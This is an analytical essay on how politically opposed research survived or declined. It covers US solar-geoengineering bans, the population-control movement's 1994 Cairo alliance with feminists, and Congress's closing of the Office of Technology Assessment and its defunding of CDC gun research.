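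Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, signed the first ban in April 2024. State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* (2024) reported that the sponsors said in private that they were aiming at chemtrails. Supporters cited a 2023 White House report on solar geoengineering as evidence for their fears, though it was a research plan that Congress had ordered. *Skies Without Consent*, by the campaigning newsletter dejuremedia, uses that report in the same way, along with a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. Official study, which a scientist would see as ordinary caution, thus gives believers something to cite.

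Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The Daily Climate's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments* quotes the Florida sponsor, Ileana Garcia, as saying that "a lot of unauthorized activity" was going on. Hester and Segall found no such activity. The state's environment department had received no applications to modify the weather in 68 years, and the new law has produced no documented violations, although it requires public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment.

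The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) extended the state's ban by adding the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine to the forbidden ways of releasing a chemical. The law still requires an "express purpose" of changing the weather, climate or sunlight, so an ordinary airliner doesn't break it, and the addition does little except mention aircraft exhaust, which the chemtrail theory mainly blames.

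| Measure | Date | Main provision | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee ban | April 2024 | Forbids releasing chemicals in order to affect temperature, weather or sunlight | Law |
| Florida ban | 2025 | Makes such releases a felony, with fines of up to $100,000 | Law |
| Louisiana ban | 2025, extended 2026 | Forbids such releases, including from aircraft engines | Law; the extension took effect on 1 August 2026 |
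| Clear Skies Act (Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene) | July 2025 | Would ban weather modification nationwide | Introduced in the House; two cosponsors |
| Air Quality Act (Rep. Greg Steube) | February 2026 | Would punish weather modification with up to five years in prison and $100,000 per violation | Introduced in the House; three cosponsors |

All five cosponsors of the federal bills are Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics. Its trackers for the *Clear Skies Act of 2025* (2025) and the *Air Quality Act of 2026* (2026) list no action after introduction. Greene filed her bill while people online were claiming, without evidence, that weather technology had caused deadly floods in Texas.

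Most of the state bills have failed too. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, while SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) counts 37 states. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 bills introduced in 29 states in the 2026 sessions, of which one passed, presumably Louisiana's extension. Part of the reason may be that a broadly worded ban could also outlaw cloud seeding, the release of silver iodide to produce rain or prevent hail. Idaho, Texas, Utah, Wyoming and North Dakota all have cloud-seeding programmes.

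### Who kept paying

Funding for the research has grown despite all this. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky projects, has a solar geoengineering programme worth more than $75 million, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tấm chắn Mặt Trời có thể giúp Trái Đất khỏi nóng lên?*, a Vietnamese report based on *Nature*. The agency has begun outdoor experiments. Its founding law gives it strong protection by preventing ministers from dissolving it during its first ten years, and ARIA chooses its programmes without ministers approving each one.

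Private donors also stayed. After Alameda, wealthy philanthropists said they would keep funding experiments, according to The Daily Climate's *Wealthy backers undeterred by failed geoengineering test*. The Degrees Initiative, a charity, supports research teams in poorer countries, and *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)* (2025) reports that those teams had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers by late 2025. Their work partly answers the complaint that rich countries would decide about geoengineering for everyone.

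Companies have raised additional money. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up with 25 employees, has reported raising $75 million to develop aircraft-based spraying, nearly as much as the budget of the whole ARIA programme. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025) found in *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* that Stardust hired a lobbying firm in early 2025 to seek US government contracts, and that the firm failed to disclose the work as the law requires and blamed a clerical error.

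### Two separate oppositions

The left-coded and right-coded opponents mostly worked separately. SCoPEx ended in March 2024, a month before Tennessee's governor signed the first state ban, and the record contains no evidence that chemtrail campaigners influenced Harvard or the Swedish Space Corporation, which called off the flight. Alameda is a strongly Democratic city, and its council gave local reasons for its decision. The three bans came from Republican legislatures, and Hester and Segall write that progressive legislators have generally neither originated nor supported such bills.

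The partisan pattern has exceptions. A Democrat, Evan Shanley, was the lead sponsor of Rhode Island's 2026 ban bill, and the House Republican leader, Michael Chippendale, backed it. The bill, *The Rhode Island Clean Air Preservation Act* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), refers to "other polluting atmospheric experiments", which is environmentalist language for a measure that conservatives have promoted elsewhere. The "Make America Healthy Again" movement, which supports many of the bans, formed around Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former Democrat and environmental lawyer who joined Trump's cabinet.

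The camps also borrow each other's arguments. In *Nearly Every Nation on Earth Agreed to a Moratorium on Geoengineering*, James Roguski calls the chemtrail theory false and bases his case for an American ban on a 2010 decision by parties to the UN biodiversity convention. Environmentalists had pushed for that decision, which exempts small scientific studies. In October 2026 Roguski published his own draft of a federal ban, which no member of Congress had introduced.

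The left and right did little to restrain each other's opposition. Environmentalists who distrust the technology did not prevent the bans in Tennessee, Florida or Louisiana, and conservative legislators had no reason to save a test in California. The bans may have pushed some people on the centre-left towards defending research. The Federation of American Scientists now argues against the bans, and Hiar (2026) reports in *Derrière les portes closes, la politique de géo-ingénierie solaire se déplace* that some mainstream environmental groups openly call for more study. But Hiar also reports, in *Inside EDF's private meeting on geoengineering*, that the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the largest such groups, was already discussing a geoengineering programme before the first ban.

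Rising temperatures are a simpler explanation for the change. Joshua Elliott, whose organisation held a summit for more than 250 people in Reykjavik in October 2026, told Heatmap News (*Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026) that Trump's second election felt like "such a nail in the coffin" for existing climate policy. If his reaction is typical, the right has helped the field by accident, because people who lose hope of cutting emissions turn to cooling the planet.

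### What the field lost and kept

The field is better funded than it was in 2021, but this is weak evidence that opposition protected it, because warming would have raised interest anyway. Harvard lost its main experiment, while ARIA, Chicago and the private companies added capacity. Influence on policy varies by place. Three American states have made outdoor work a crime, but *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) describes governments and companies increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage, and those governments will want scientific advice whatever activists think.

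Opponents did the most harm by limiting which questions researchers could study. They can run a climate model without local permission, but an outdoor test needs a launch site, a lease or a permit, and whoever grants it can refuse. A Swedish space company and a five-member city council were each able to stop a project that had funding and scientific support. As a result, researchers know much more about simulated particles than real ones, a gap that SCoPEx would have helped to close.

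Stopping the university projects may also have left more of the field to people who answer to fewer critics. Harvard had an outside committee that could ask awkward questions in public, while a company such as Stardust answers to investors. Stardust started before SCoPEx formally ended, so Harvard's withdrawal did not lead to its founding. But a start-up that loses a launch site can look for one in another country, and it has less reason than a university to care about an open letter.

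## What happened to population research and family planning?

Unlike researchers who study solar geoengineering, the population movement came to terms with some of its opponents. For three decades after the Second World War, it tried to slow world population growth, mainly by promoting contraception in poor countries. Critics on the left accused it of controlling the poor, and critics on the right accused it of promoting abortion. In 1994 the movement allied with feminists, who had been among its fiercest critics, and officially replaced the goal of fewer births with women's health and rights.

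The movement had close ties to demography, the academic study of births, deaths and migration, but a demographer need not share its aim of lowering birth rates. Historians call the movement's members neo-Malthusians, after Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who argued that population grows faster than the food supply. Neo-Malthusians believed that rapid population growth kept countries poor and that people would be better off with smaller families.

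### The movement at its height

In 1952 the philanthropist John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council, which paid for research and advised governments. The Ford Foundation began funding population work in the same year and had spent $270 million on it by the end of the 1960s, according to Frey (2011), *Neo-Malthusianism and development*. Only three American universities offered graduate training in demography in 1950, and Ford helped set up 16 programmes over the next 15 years. American demography therefore owed much of its size to funders who already thought population growth was dangerous.

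Demographers supplied arguments in return. In 1958 Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover argued that a country with many children has to spend its income on feeding and teaching them, which leaves less to invest. Hodgson and Watkins (1997), in *Feminists and neo-Malthusians*, describe the routine that foundations and family planning groups had worked out by the early 1960s for persuading a government to act. Foundations paid for people from the country to study demography in the United States, where they learned to see population growth as a crisis. Researchers then surveyed local people about contraception. The surveys were real research, but the movement also used the answers to convince doubtful leaders that people wanted contraception. Finally, a few private clinics showed that a national programme could work.

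The movement first met opposition from both ideological camps in the 1950s. At the 1954 United Nations population conference in Rome, Catholic and communist delegates together blocked any discussion of action. Frey reports that Catholic and socialist countries also limited the UN's Population Commission to collecting and publishing data.

This resistance faded in the 1960s as India and other countries became more worried about their own growth. By 1970, 88% of Americans thought the world had a population problem. The United States spent $120 million to $180 million a year on family planning abroad from the late 1960s to 1980, and it pushed for the UN population fund (now UNFPA), which began work in 1969. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the next two decades. He and Anne Ehrlich later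 proposed laws that would make a third child illegal and require the woman to have an abortion. The leading population organisations rejected such ideas, partly because they had to reassure nervous politicians.

### Bucharest and the critics on the left

The movement's leaders expected the UN's 1974 conference in Bucharest to adopt their programme. Instead, delegates from poor countries argued that "development is the best contraceptive" and asked for better terms of trade and more aid. Rockefeller himself publicly accepted much of their case. The conference did endorse family planning, but as the right of couples and individuals to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have.

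Few neo-Malthusians objected to this wording, because it answered the charge of neo-colonialism. Hodgson and Watkins think the neo-Malthusians conceded more than they realized. If people have a right to contraception, nobody needs to prove that it makes a country richer, but governments also have much less excuse for pressing anyone to use it.

The delegates' suspicions had some basis. A secret study for the US National Security Council that year named 13 countries where America had a special strategic interest in slower population growth. It advised officials to play down any imperial motive by repeatedly saying that they cared about individual rights and economic development.

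American feminists were divided. Liberal feminists wanted legal contraception and abortion, so they had little quarrel with the population control movement. On the left, the historian Linda Gordon traced the movement's origins to eugenics, and Bonnie Mass described it as a way to preserve Western power by controlling the wombs of Third World women. Neither rejected population control in principle. Gordon would have accepted it under democratic control, and Mass admired birth planning in China and Cuba. The movement mostly ignored these critics because they had little scientific standing and also attacked capitalism.

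Events in India made the criticism harder to ignore. During the state of emergency that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in 1975, government employees and doctors had to meet sterilisation quotas, and some states withdrew food rations from couples with more than three children. Doctors performed 8.26 million sterilisations in 1976, most of them on poor men. The programme became the main issue in the 1977 election, which Gandhi lost. China introduced its one-child policy two years later and enforced it with compulsory sterilisations and abortions, including some abortions after the sixth month of pregnancy.

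The movement bears more responsibility for India than for China. Western foundations had helped to build India's programme, and the Swedish and Norwegian aid agencies and UNFPA kept supporting it during the Emergency. A public outcry eventually forced Sweden to withdraw. Foreigners contributed little to the Chinese policy, though UNFPA gave it modest funds, equipment and advice. Even this support led critics to argue that talk of individual choice concealed the old aim of fewer births.

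### Mexico City and the critics on the right

The Catholic Church opposed the movement from the start. President Eisenhower refused to fund birth control abroad because he thought it would violate the convictions of many taxpayers. In 1972 President Nixon, who was facing re-election, disowned his own population commission's report after it recommended legal abortion. The Supreme Court legalised abortion nationally the next year, and a large movement formed to reverse the decision.

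That movement had an ally in the White House by 1984, when the UN held its next population conference, in Mexico City. Ronald Reagan's delegation said that population growth was "a neutral phenomenon" in economic development, and blamed poverty more on excessive state control of the economy. The United States then stopped funding foreign family planning organisations that also provided abortions, even if they paid for the abortions with money from other sources. Every Republican president since has applied some version of this rule, known as the Mexico City policy.

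Hodgson and Watkins show that in the 1980s the population division of USAID, the American aid agency, protected its budget and staff by cutting every link with abortion and changing its stated purpose to providing family planning as health care for mothers and children. Frey's claim that the movement lost its most generous donor is therefore too strong for that decade.

The movement was also losing the scientific argument. The economist Julian Simon claimed in 1977 that population growth could stimulate an economy, and a 1986 report from the National Academy of Sciences weakened the economic case for population programmes. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations had already cut their spending on them, so the movement depended more on governments just as the most important government turned against its reasoning.

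Left and right agreed on more than either liked to admit. In *Thirty years of 'strange bedmates'*, Senderowicz and Nandagiri (2025) argue that conservatives, who linked abortion with forced sterilisation, brought opposition to coercion into American aid policy before people associated that opposition with feminism. Some feminists welcomed the Reagan administration's view that poverty was the real problem and population growth only a symptom, although they strongly opposed its abortion policy.

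### The alliance at Cairo

By the early 1990s the Cold War had ended, and so had the fear that crowded countries would turn communist. Birth rates were falling in much of the world, and the public had lost interest. The population movement needed a new reason to exist, and the International Women's Health Coalition, a feminist group founded in 1980 with a grant from a population organisation, offered one. Its president, Joan Dunlop, thought the right's attack on family planning had given feminists an opportunity, because it was driving liberals in the population establishment to look for allies.

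Survey research made the alliance easier. Demographers say married women have an "unmet need" for contraception if they say they want to stop or delay having children but are not using it. Steven Sinding of the Rockefeller Foundation compared countries' official targets with what women said they wanted, and concluded that every country would reach its target if women had only the children they wished for. A government could therefore drop its targets without giving up the lower birth rate it wanted.

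At a 1994 conference in Cairo, delegates from 179 countries adopted a Programme of Action that rejected coercion, incentives for using contraception, and quotas for clinic staff. It never uses the phrase "population problem", although it still includes the claim that slower growth helps countries fight poverty. Hodgson and Watkins had expected feminists and neo-Malthusians to clash at the conference, but found them working together against the Vatican, which wanted to remove every endorsement of abortion.

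Feminists gained a promise of money for women's health and could use clinics and aid offices that the population movement had spent decades building. Population organisations gained the support of people who had previously attacked them, and a justification that no longer depended on what economists found. The Cairo agreement rested partly on the claim that countries need equality between the sexes before low birth rates can last, and demographers knew of many exceptions. But education and health care for women are worth having even if they don't lower the birth rate.

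In return, the movement gave up the right to press or pay women to have fewer children, and it became awkward to say in public why fewer births might be desirable. Many of its new partners did not share its basic belief that population was a problem. Adrienne Germain, the coalition's vice president, said that probably by far the majority of her constituency did not. Bella Abzug, a former congresswoman who led another feminist group, urged everyone involved to renounce "populationist ends."

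Hodgson and Watkins judged the 1994 alliance fragile because its partners agreed mainly that women should be able to get contraception. Earlier alliances had held together because the partners agreed that certain people should have fewer children and each had something the other needed. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger had formed one with eugenicists in the 1920s, and her successors formed another with population specialists in the 1950s.

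### Where the money went

Soon afterwards, according to Hodgson and Watkins, abortion opponents in the House of Representatives cut USAID's population budget for 1996 to 14% of its 1995 spending. The cut lasted until the 1996 elections weakened the abortion opponents. The field would probably have faced this fight without the alliance, because the House members wanted to restore Reagan's restrictions, which were ten years older. But the alliance made it harder for population organisations to settle with conservatives by giving up support for abortion.

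The longer record is harder to interpret because each count covers something slightly different. The table combines figures from *Stall in fertility decline in Eastern African countries* (Ezeh, Mberu and Emina, 2009), Frey, and *Aligning Funding and Need for Family Planning*, a study of aid records. "Population aid" here includes money for HIV/AIDS.

| What the figure covers | Earlier | Later | Source |
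|---|---|---|---|
| International funding for family planning, per year | $168 million (1971) | $512 million (1985) | Ezeh and colleagues |
| Donor support for contraceptives and family planning services | $560 million (1995) | $460 million (2003) | Ezeh and colleagues |
| Yearly spending on family planning services | Over $600 million (late 1990s) | $340 million (2007) | Frey |
| Health aid that donors recorded as family planning | $134 million (2004) | $1.0 billion (2014) | *Aligning Funding and Need for Family Planning* |
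| Family planning's share of population aid | About 54% (1995) | Under 5% (2006–07) | Ezeh and colleagues |

Funding roughly tripled between 1971 and 1985, a period that included the Bucharest conference and the Indian emergency. American prices rose to about 2.7 times their 1971 level over the same period, so if these figures aren't adjusted for inflation, the real increase was small. After the Cairo conference, money for family planning fell for about a decade and then recovered.

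AIDS explains much of the fall in family planning's share of aid. *Sexual and reproductive health services in universal health coverage*, a review of evidence from poorer countries, reports that aid for everything on the Cairo agenda rose from $0.60 to $7.00 per woman of reproductive age between 1994 and 2014. In 2012, 65% of it went to HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and 9% to family planning. Donors were responding to an epidemic, and many would have done so without the Cairo agreement. But the agenda put HIV and family planning under one heading, so total spending could grow while family planning, the movement's original work, received a smaller share.

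Donors also failed to keep the promise that had attracted feminists. They gave about $2.3 billion for reproductive health in 2003, according to *The Birth of Reproductive Health*. The Cairo target for 2005 was $6.1 billion. In 2007 they were still giving only a third of a larger, revised target for 2009, according to *Population policies, programmes and the environment*.

Ezeh and colleagues suggest that the decline in support harmed African women. They found that the fall in birth rates had stalled in Kenya and Tanzania but continued among the most educated women there. Across Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe, groups whose birth rates stalled also used less contraception and had more unmet need for it. This would be expected if public clinics deteriorated and poorer women had nowhere else to go. But they lacked regional data on budgets, and women in the groups that stalled also increasingly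 wanted larger families, which a shortage of clinics would not obviously explain.

### How far the critics were right

The critics were clearly right about coercion, and they were also right that the movement exaggerated the danger of population growth. Food production in developing countries grew by 75% between 1954 and 1973 while population grew by 60%, and famines were far smaller than Ehrlich had predicted.

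The claim that development does more than contraception to lower birth rates is partly right. In South Korea and Taiwan, fertility had begun to fall before the national programmes started. But Hodgson and Watkins point to Kenya, where foreign money paid for training clinic workers and the use of birth control rose steadily for almost two decades before the birth rate fell. They doubt that the programme had no effect. Reagan's claim that population growth is neutral does not hold as a general rule either, since some economists found that population growth went with slower growth in income per person in the 1980s.

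Critics on the left also predicted that population organisations would adopt feminist language and carry on as before. Betsy Hartmann, a feminist opponent of population control, called Cairo a welcome reform that left the neo-Malthusian view of population growth essentially intact. The Corner House's *A Decade After Cairo* objected that the programme did too little to challenge the free-market economic policies that were damaging women's health. Senderowicz and Nandagiri support the prediction about feminist language with the case of Family Planning 2020, a partnership that spoke of rights and empowerment but set out to add 120 million users of modern contraceptives. A study in one participating country linked such targets to pressure on women and outright coercion. Studies in others found that health workers were reluctant to remove contraceptive implants on request. These abuses are far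 smaller than those of the 1970s, but the old goal survived in some clinics.

Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the best-known history of the movement, gave both sides material. According to Publishers Weekly's *Fatal Misconception*, Connelly describes an oppressive movement that failed to deliver the economic and environmental benefits it promised. He openly supports reproductive rights, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Family planning gone awry* notes. Yet *New Book Cites US and UN-Manufactured Scares over Population Growth*, from the conservative Catholic lobby group C-Fam, used his findings against UN population work. Gardiner's *Global Population Control*, a Catholic review, claimed that his evidence really supports the opponents of abortion. Kristof, in *Matthew Connelly*, defended the family planners by comparing them with doctors, who also did a great deal of harm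 before they became useful. He thought the planners had left the world far better off.

### Did the alliance save the field?

The movement's institutions survived. UNFPA was working in about 150 countries by 2011, and the Population Council still exists. The International Planned Parenthood Federation, which had worked with neo-Malthusians since the 1950s, kept its network but reversed part of its purpose. In its 1995 plan, it promised to protect women's health against "the pressures of imposed demographic goals". Some of this would have happened without Cairo, since USAID had already found in the 1980s that it could keep its programme by calling it health care. The alliance probably helped the movement's reputation more than its budget.

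People in the field lost much of their freedom to choose their questions and words. They could still work on birth rates, but they increasingly described that work in terms of rights or "population dynamics", which Senderowicz and Nandagiri call a euphemism for reducing fertility. Their influence on policy lasted longest abroad. By 1991, 69 countries had official population policies, including many whose governments had distrusted the idea at Bucharest.

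Demography suffered less damage, partly because the critics mainly targeted clinics and aid budgets. Seccombe, in *Marxism and demography*, complained in the 1980s that the main journals hardly acknowledged feminist scholarship. Hodgson and Watkins could not recall hearing the radical criticisms in their graduate training. Demographers also remained free to contradict the movement, as they did over economic growth and again over the claims made at Cairo. This insulation also had a drawback. In *Fatal Misconception*, a review of Connelly's book, the demographer McQuillan observes that his discipline has been more involved in social policy than most social sciences but has written rather little about that involvement.

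Both groups remained dependent on a single donor despite the alliance. The United States provided 70% of the family planning aid recorded between 2004 and 2014, so each change of president put much of the work at risk. In July 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID while cutting almost every kind of foreign aid, so the closure is weak evidence about the strength of family planning's critics. Demographers also lost support, because USAID had been the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, the household surveys that Ezeh and colleagues used.

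## How did the 1995–96 Congress treat its technology office and gun-injury research?

The Congress that cut USAID's population budget for 1996 also closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its own source of advice on science and technology, in 1995. In 1996 it took away the money the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had been spending on gun-injury research. Republicans controlled both chambers and held the House for the first time in 40 years.

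These two cases help to test whether answering to both parties protects researchers. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported to a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, while the gun researchers had determined opponents on the right and sympathisers on the left. OTA's most damaging critics were conservatives, though Democrats sometimes complained too, and the left hardly attacked the gun research at all, so neither case is a pure example of attack from both sides.

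### A board with six members from each party

Congress created OTA in 1972 because it wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's officials. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes an oversight board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The board appointed the director, and its chair alternated between the House and Senate.

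This structure gave little protection at first. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, writes that several board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In 1977, when Democratic senator Edward Kennedy chaired the board, OTA's first director resigned abruptly and a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". Conservative columnist William Safire called OTA "the happy hunting ground for Kennedy apparatchiks". Kennedy denied trying to take over, and the director denied that anyone had forced him out.

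The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor, ended the practice of hiring board members' aides, even though a senator threatened to halve his budget over it. He left in early 1979 after a dispute with Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator on the board, who objected to a planned study of population growth that discussed contraception.

Peterson's successor, John Gibbons, led OTA until 1993 and established its routine. A committee chair would ask for a study, usually with the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and the board had to approve it. A small staff team then gathered the existing evidence. A panel drawn from opposing interests advised the team, and outside reviewers critiqued its work. OTA consulted perhaps 2,000 outsiders a year. A typical report took 18 to 24 months, cost about half a million dollars, and listed policy options without recommending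 one.

Some of these reports changed policy. In 1983 OTA found no scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress restricted employers' use of them. A 1994 report on new computers for the Social Security Administration helped Congress save several hundred million dollars, more than ten years of OTA's budget.

### Bimber's theory of neutrality

Bimber (1996), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, used OTA to test his argument that an office is pushed towards neutrality when its overseers disagree with each other. A president's advisers have one employer, who wants support for policies already chosen, so they feel pressure to provide it. OTA had to satisfy rival parties and rival committees. On this theory, its staff could have strong opinions but strategically kept them out of their reports.

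The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a reputation for bias while one senator seemed to dominate it. Its reputation improved greatly once its staff no longer owed their jobs to individual board members. By 1991, a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). OTA earned that credibility in large part by insisting on avoiding firm positions.

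Republicans had less influence over OTA than their share of board seats suggests. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so every House committee chair who requested a study in that period was a Democrat. Republicans on the board could block a request, but they had less power to start one.

OTA's reports on missile defence did the most lasting damage to its standing with Republicans. In 1984 it published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter wrote it under contract, without the usual advisory panel, and judged a near-perfect defence too unlikely to base national policy on. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's general procedures that year but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Gibbons chose three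 reviewers, who commended the paper, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

OTA published two fuller reports on the subject, in 1985 and 1988, both also pessimistic. Democrats used the second to argue for cutting the programme, and the Republican senator Jesse Helms declared that OTA had lost any pretence of objectivity. Skipping the advisory panel in 1984 was a mistake, but the later reports suggest that a panel would not have prevented the quarrel, because any clear technical answer helped one party once the two disagreed about whether a weapon would work.

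Complaints from the other direction were milder. Some Democrats disliked OTA's reports on deregulation. In a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove argued that OTA's appearance of objectivity hid the value judgements in its work. He wanted Congress to have a different kind of technology assessment, with ordinary citizens taking part, rather than none.

### The votes of 1995

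The new Republican majority had promised to cut government spending, starting with Congress itself, which Graves (2018), in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress*, sums up in the slogan "Cut Congress First". The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the smallest congressional agency. It had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

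Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, argued that other agencies could do the same work, though he admitted that OTA had done a good job. Other critics called its reports too slow. Keiper thinks that many leading Republicans also considered OTA too liberal but rarely said so in public.

OTA nearly survived in the House. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed cutting it to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the House first rejected the plan by 214 votes to 213. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote, and the next day the leaders cancelled the result. The House then approved the plan by 220 to 204.

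The Senate defeated a similar plan on 20 July by 54 to 45, as AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) reports. Its sponsors included both Kennedy and Hatch, who had been on opposite sides of the quarrels of the 1970s, which suggests that OTA's neutrality had won it some real supporters. The plan would have passed if five of the 54 had changed sides. Even then, OTA might have lost its funding, because all but one of the Republicans expected to negotiate the final bill seemed to oppose it. The negotiators agreed on 27 July to end the funding, and both chambers then had to accept or reject the budget for the whole legislative branch. OTA closed on 29 September.

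### Did neutrality leave OTA without defenders?

Cato Unbound's essay argues that neutrality kept OTA from making enemies but also left it without a constituency, and suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the support of one party. The historian Gregory Kunkle wrote in 1995 that an office that dodges every controversy "risks becoming invisible". In *The Death of an Agency*, Bimber (1998) argues that Congress chose to cut OTA because it had a tiny budget, little visibility and no constituency, so members could look thrifty without offending the powerful interests behind larger programmes.

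OTA had defenders in Congress, where 220 representatives and 45 senators voted to save its work, but it lacked people outside Congress who would hold members accountable for closing it. That summer AIP warned its readers, mostly scientists, that the office could disappear unless voters told their representatives that they cared.

Neutrality can't be the whole reason for OTA's weakness, because three other neutral agencies survived the same Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, the Congressional Research Service answers questions from any member, and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) audits federal programmes. Senate leaders wanted to cut the GAO's budget by a quarter but did not propose to close it. Members used these agencies constantly, but OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, and the 1994 election replaced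 all of them. Keiper adds that the large group of new members hardly knew OTA existed.

If OTA had relied on one party, the obvious choice would have been the Democrats, who had just lost both chambers. A closer alliance with them would have given Republicans another reason to close the office. It could have helped only later, when Democrats returned to power.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against restoring some of the office's capacity. It voted against reopening OTA by 236 to 191 in 2017 and, largely on party lines, by 217 to 195 in 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In 2019 a Democratic House approved $6 million for OTA, but the final law left it out. A few senior Republicans backed reviving OTA, though Graves worried that the mostly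 Democratic support could politicise a new office.

Much of OTA's work later resumed at the GAO. Congress gave the GAO a small trial programme in technology assessment in 2002, and by 2019 the GAO had produced 16 assessments. That year it opened a science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand to 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) described that office as still having to earn legislators' trust.

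### The Dickey Amendment

The CDC began studying violence as a public health problem in the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s its injury centre was spending about $2.6 million a year on gun research. One study it funded, led by the physician Arthur Kellermann and published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, compared people killed in their homes with similar neighbours. It found that keeping a gun at home was associated with 2.7 times the risk of homicide there. Critics replied that people who already face danger may be more likely to buy a gun. The researchers adjusted for some signs of danger, such as a history of violence in the household, but could not rule out this explanation.

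The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress accused the centre of campaigning for gun control, and they had some evidence. The centre's director, Mark Rosenberg, had told *The Washington Post* in 1994 that he wanted the public to see guns as it had come to see cigarettes. A 1995 newsletter partly funded by a CDC grant encouraged readers to picket gun manufacturers.

Opponents first tried to abolish the whole injury centre and failed. Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas, then added a sentence to the spending law for 1997, which Congress passed in September 1996. The sentence barred the centre from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the centre had spent on gun research, to work on brain injuries. The House refused by more than 100 votes to restore the money.

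The amendment did not ban research, but nobody at the CDC could be sure where research ended and advocacy began, and the loss of $2.6 million had shown officials that a mistake might lead to budget cuts. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that the CDC asked researchers it funded to notify it before publishing anything on firearms, then passed the information to the National Rifle Association. Congress soon applied the same restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

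### How much research disappeared

In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017), David Stark and Nigam Shah used the number of deaths from each major cause to predict its research funding and publications. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence received about $22 million in federal research money, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. It had 4.5% of the predicted publications.

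These figures show how small the field was, but they do not measure what the amendment removed. If the CDC had kept spending $2.6 million a year, it would have added only about $30 million over the same period, and the field would still have been far below the prediction. The amendment may have had a larger effect by stopping the field from growing, since the CDC's programme was expanding in the early 1990s and would probably not have stayed at $2.6 million.

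According to Ted Alcorn's 2017 count of publications in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, gun violence research grew until the late 1990s and then levelled off. Its share of all scientific publications fell by nearly two-thirds between 1998 and 2012. Gun homicides had dropped sharply after 1993, so some researchers and donors would have lost interest anyway. But the CDC's programme shrank to almost nothing, and falling crime does not explain why Congress reassigned the exact amount of its budget.

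### The return of the money

Dickey later changed his mind. In July 2012, days after a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Colorado, he and Rosenberg, his former opponent, argued together in *The Washington Post* that the government should fund research on gun injuries. That December another gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama told the CDC to resume the research and asked Congress for $10 million, but Congress did not provide it.

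After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, Congress attached a statement to a spending law confirming that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it provided no money. Funding came only after Democrats won the House that November. They asked for $50 million, and the Republican Senate accepted $25 million for 2020, divided equally between the CDC and the NIH. Dickey's sentence stayed in the law, but the CDC's half was nearly three times its old budget for gun-injury research, even after inflation.

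The programme has been less secure since Trump returned to office. In April 2025 the health department's mass layoffs removed many of the injury centre's violence-prevention staff, and the White House then proposed abolishing the centre in its 2026 budget. Congress kept the centre in the spending law it passed early in 2026. The layoffs covered about 10,000 jobs across the department, so they are weak evidence of hostility to gun research in particular. But the grant programme needs staff to run it, and Congress can protect its funding more easily than their jobs.

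### Why one came back

| | Office of Technology Assessment | CDC gun-injury research |
|---|---|---|
| Main opponents | Republicans, with milder complaints from Democrats | Republicans and gun-rights groups |
| Yearly budget before the cut | $22 million | $2.6 million |
| Defenders at the time | Members of both parties, few people outside Congress | Mostly Democrats, doctors and gun-control groups |
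| What Congress removed | The whole office | The research money, but not the injury centre |
| What returned | Similar work at the GAO from 2002; OTA itself never reopened | $25 million a year from 2020, at the CDC and NIH |

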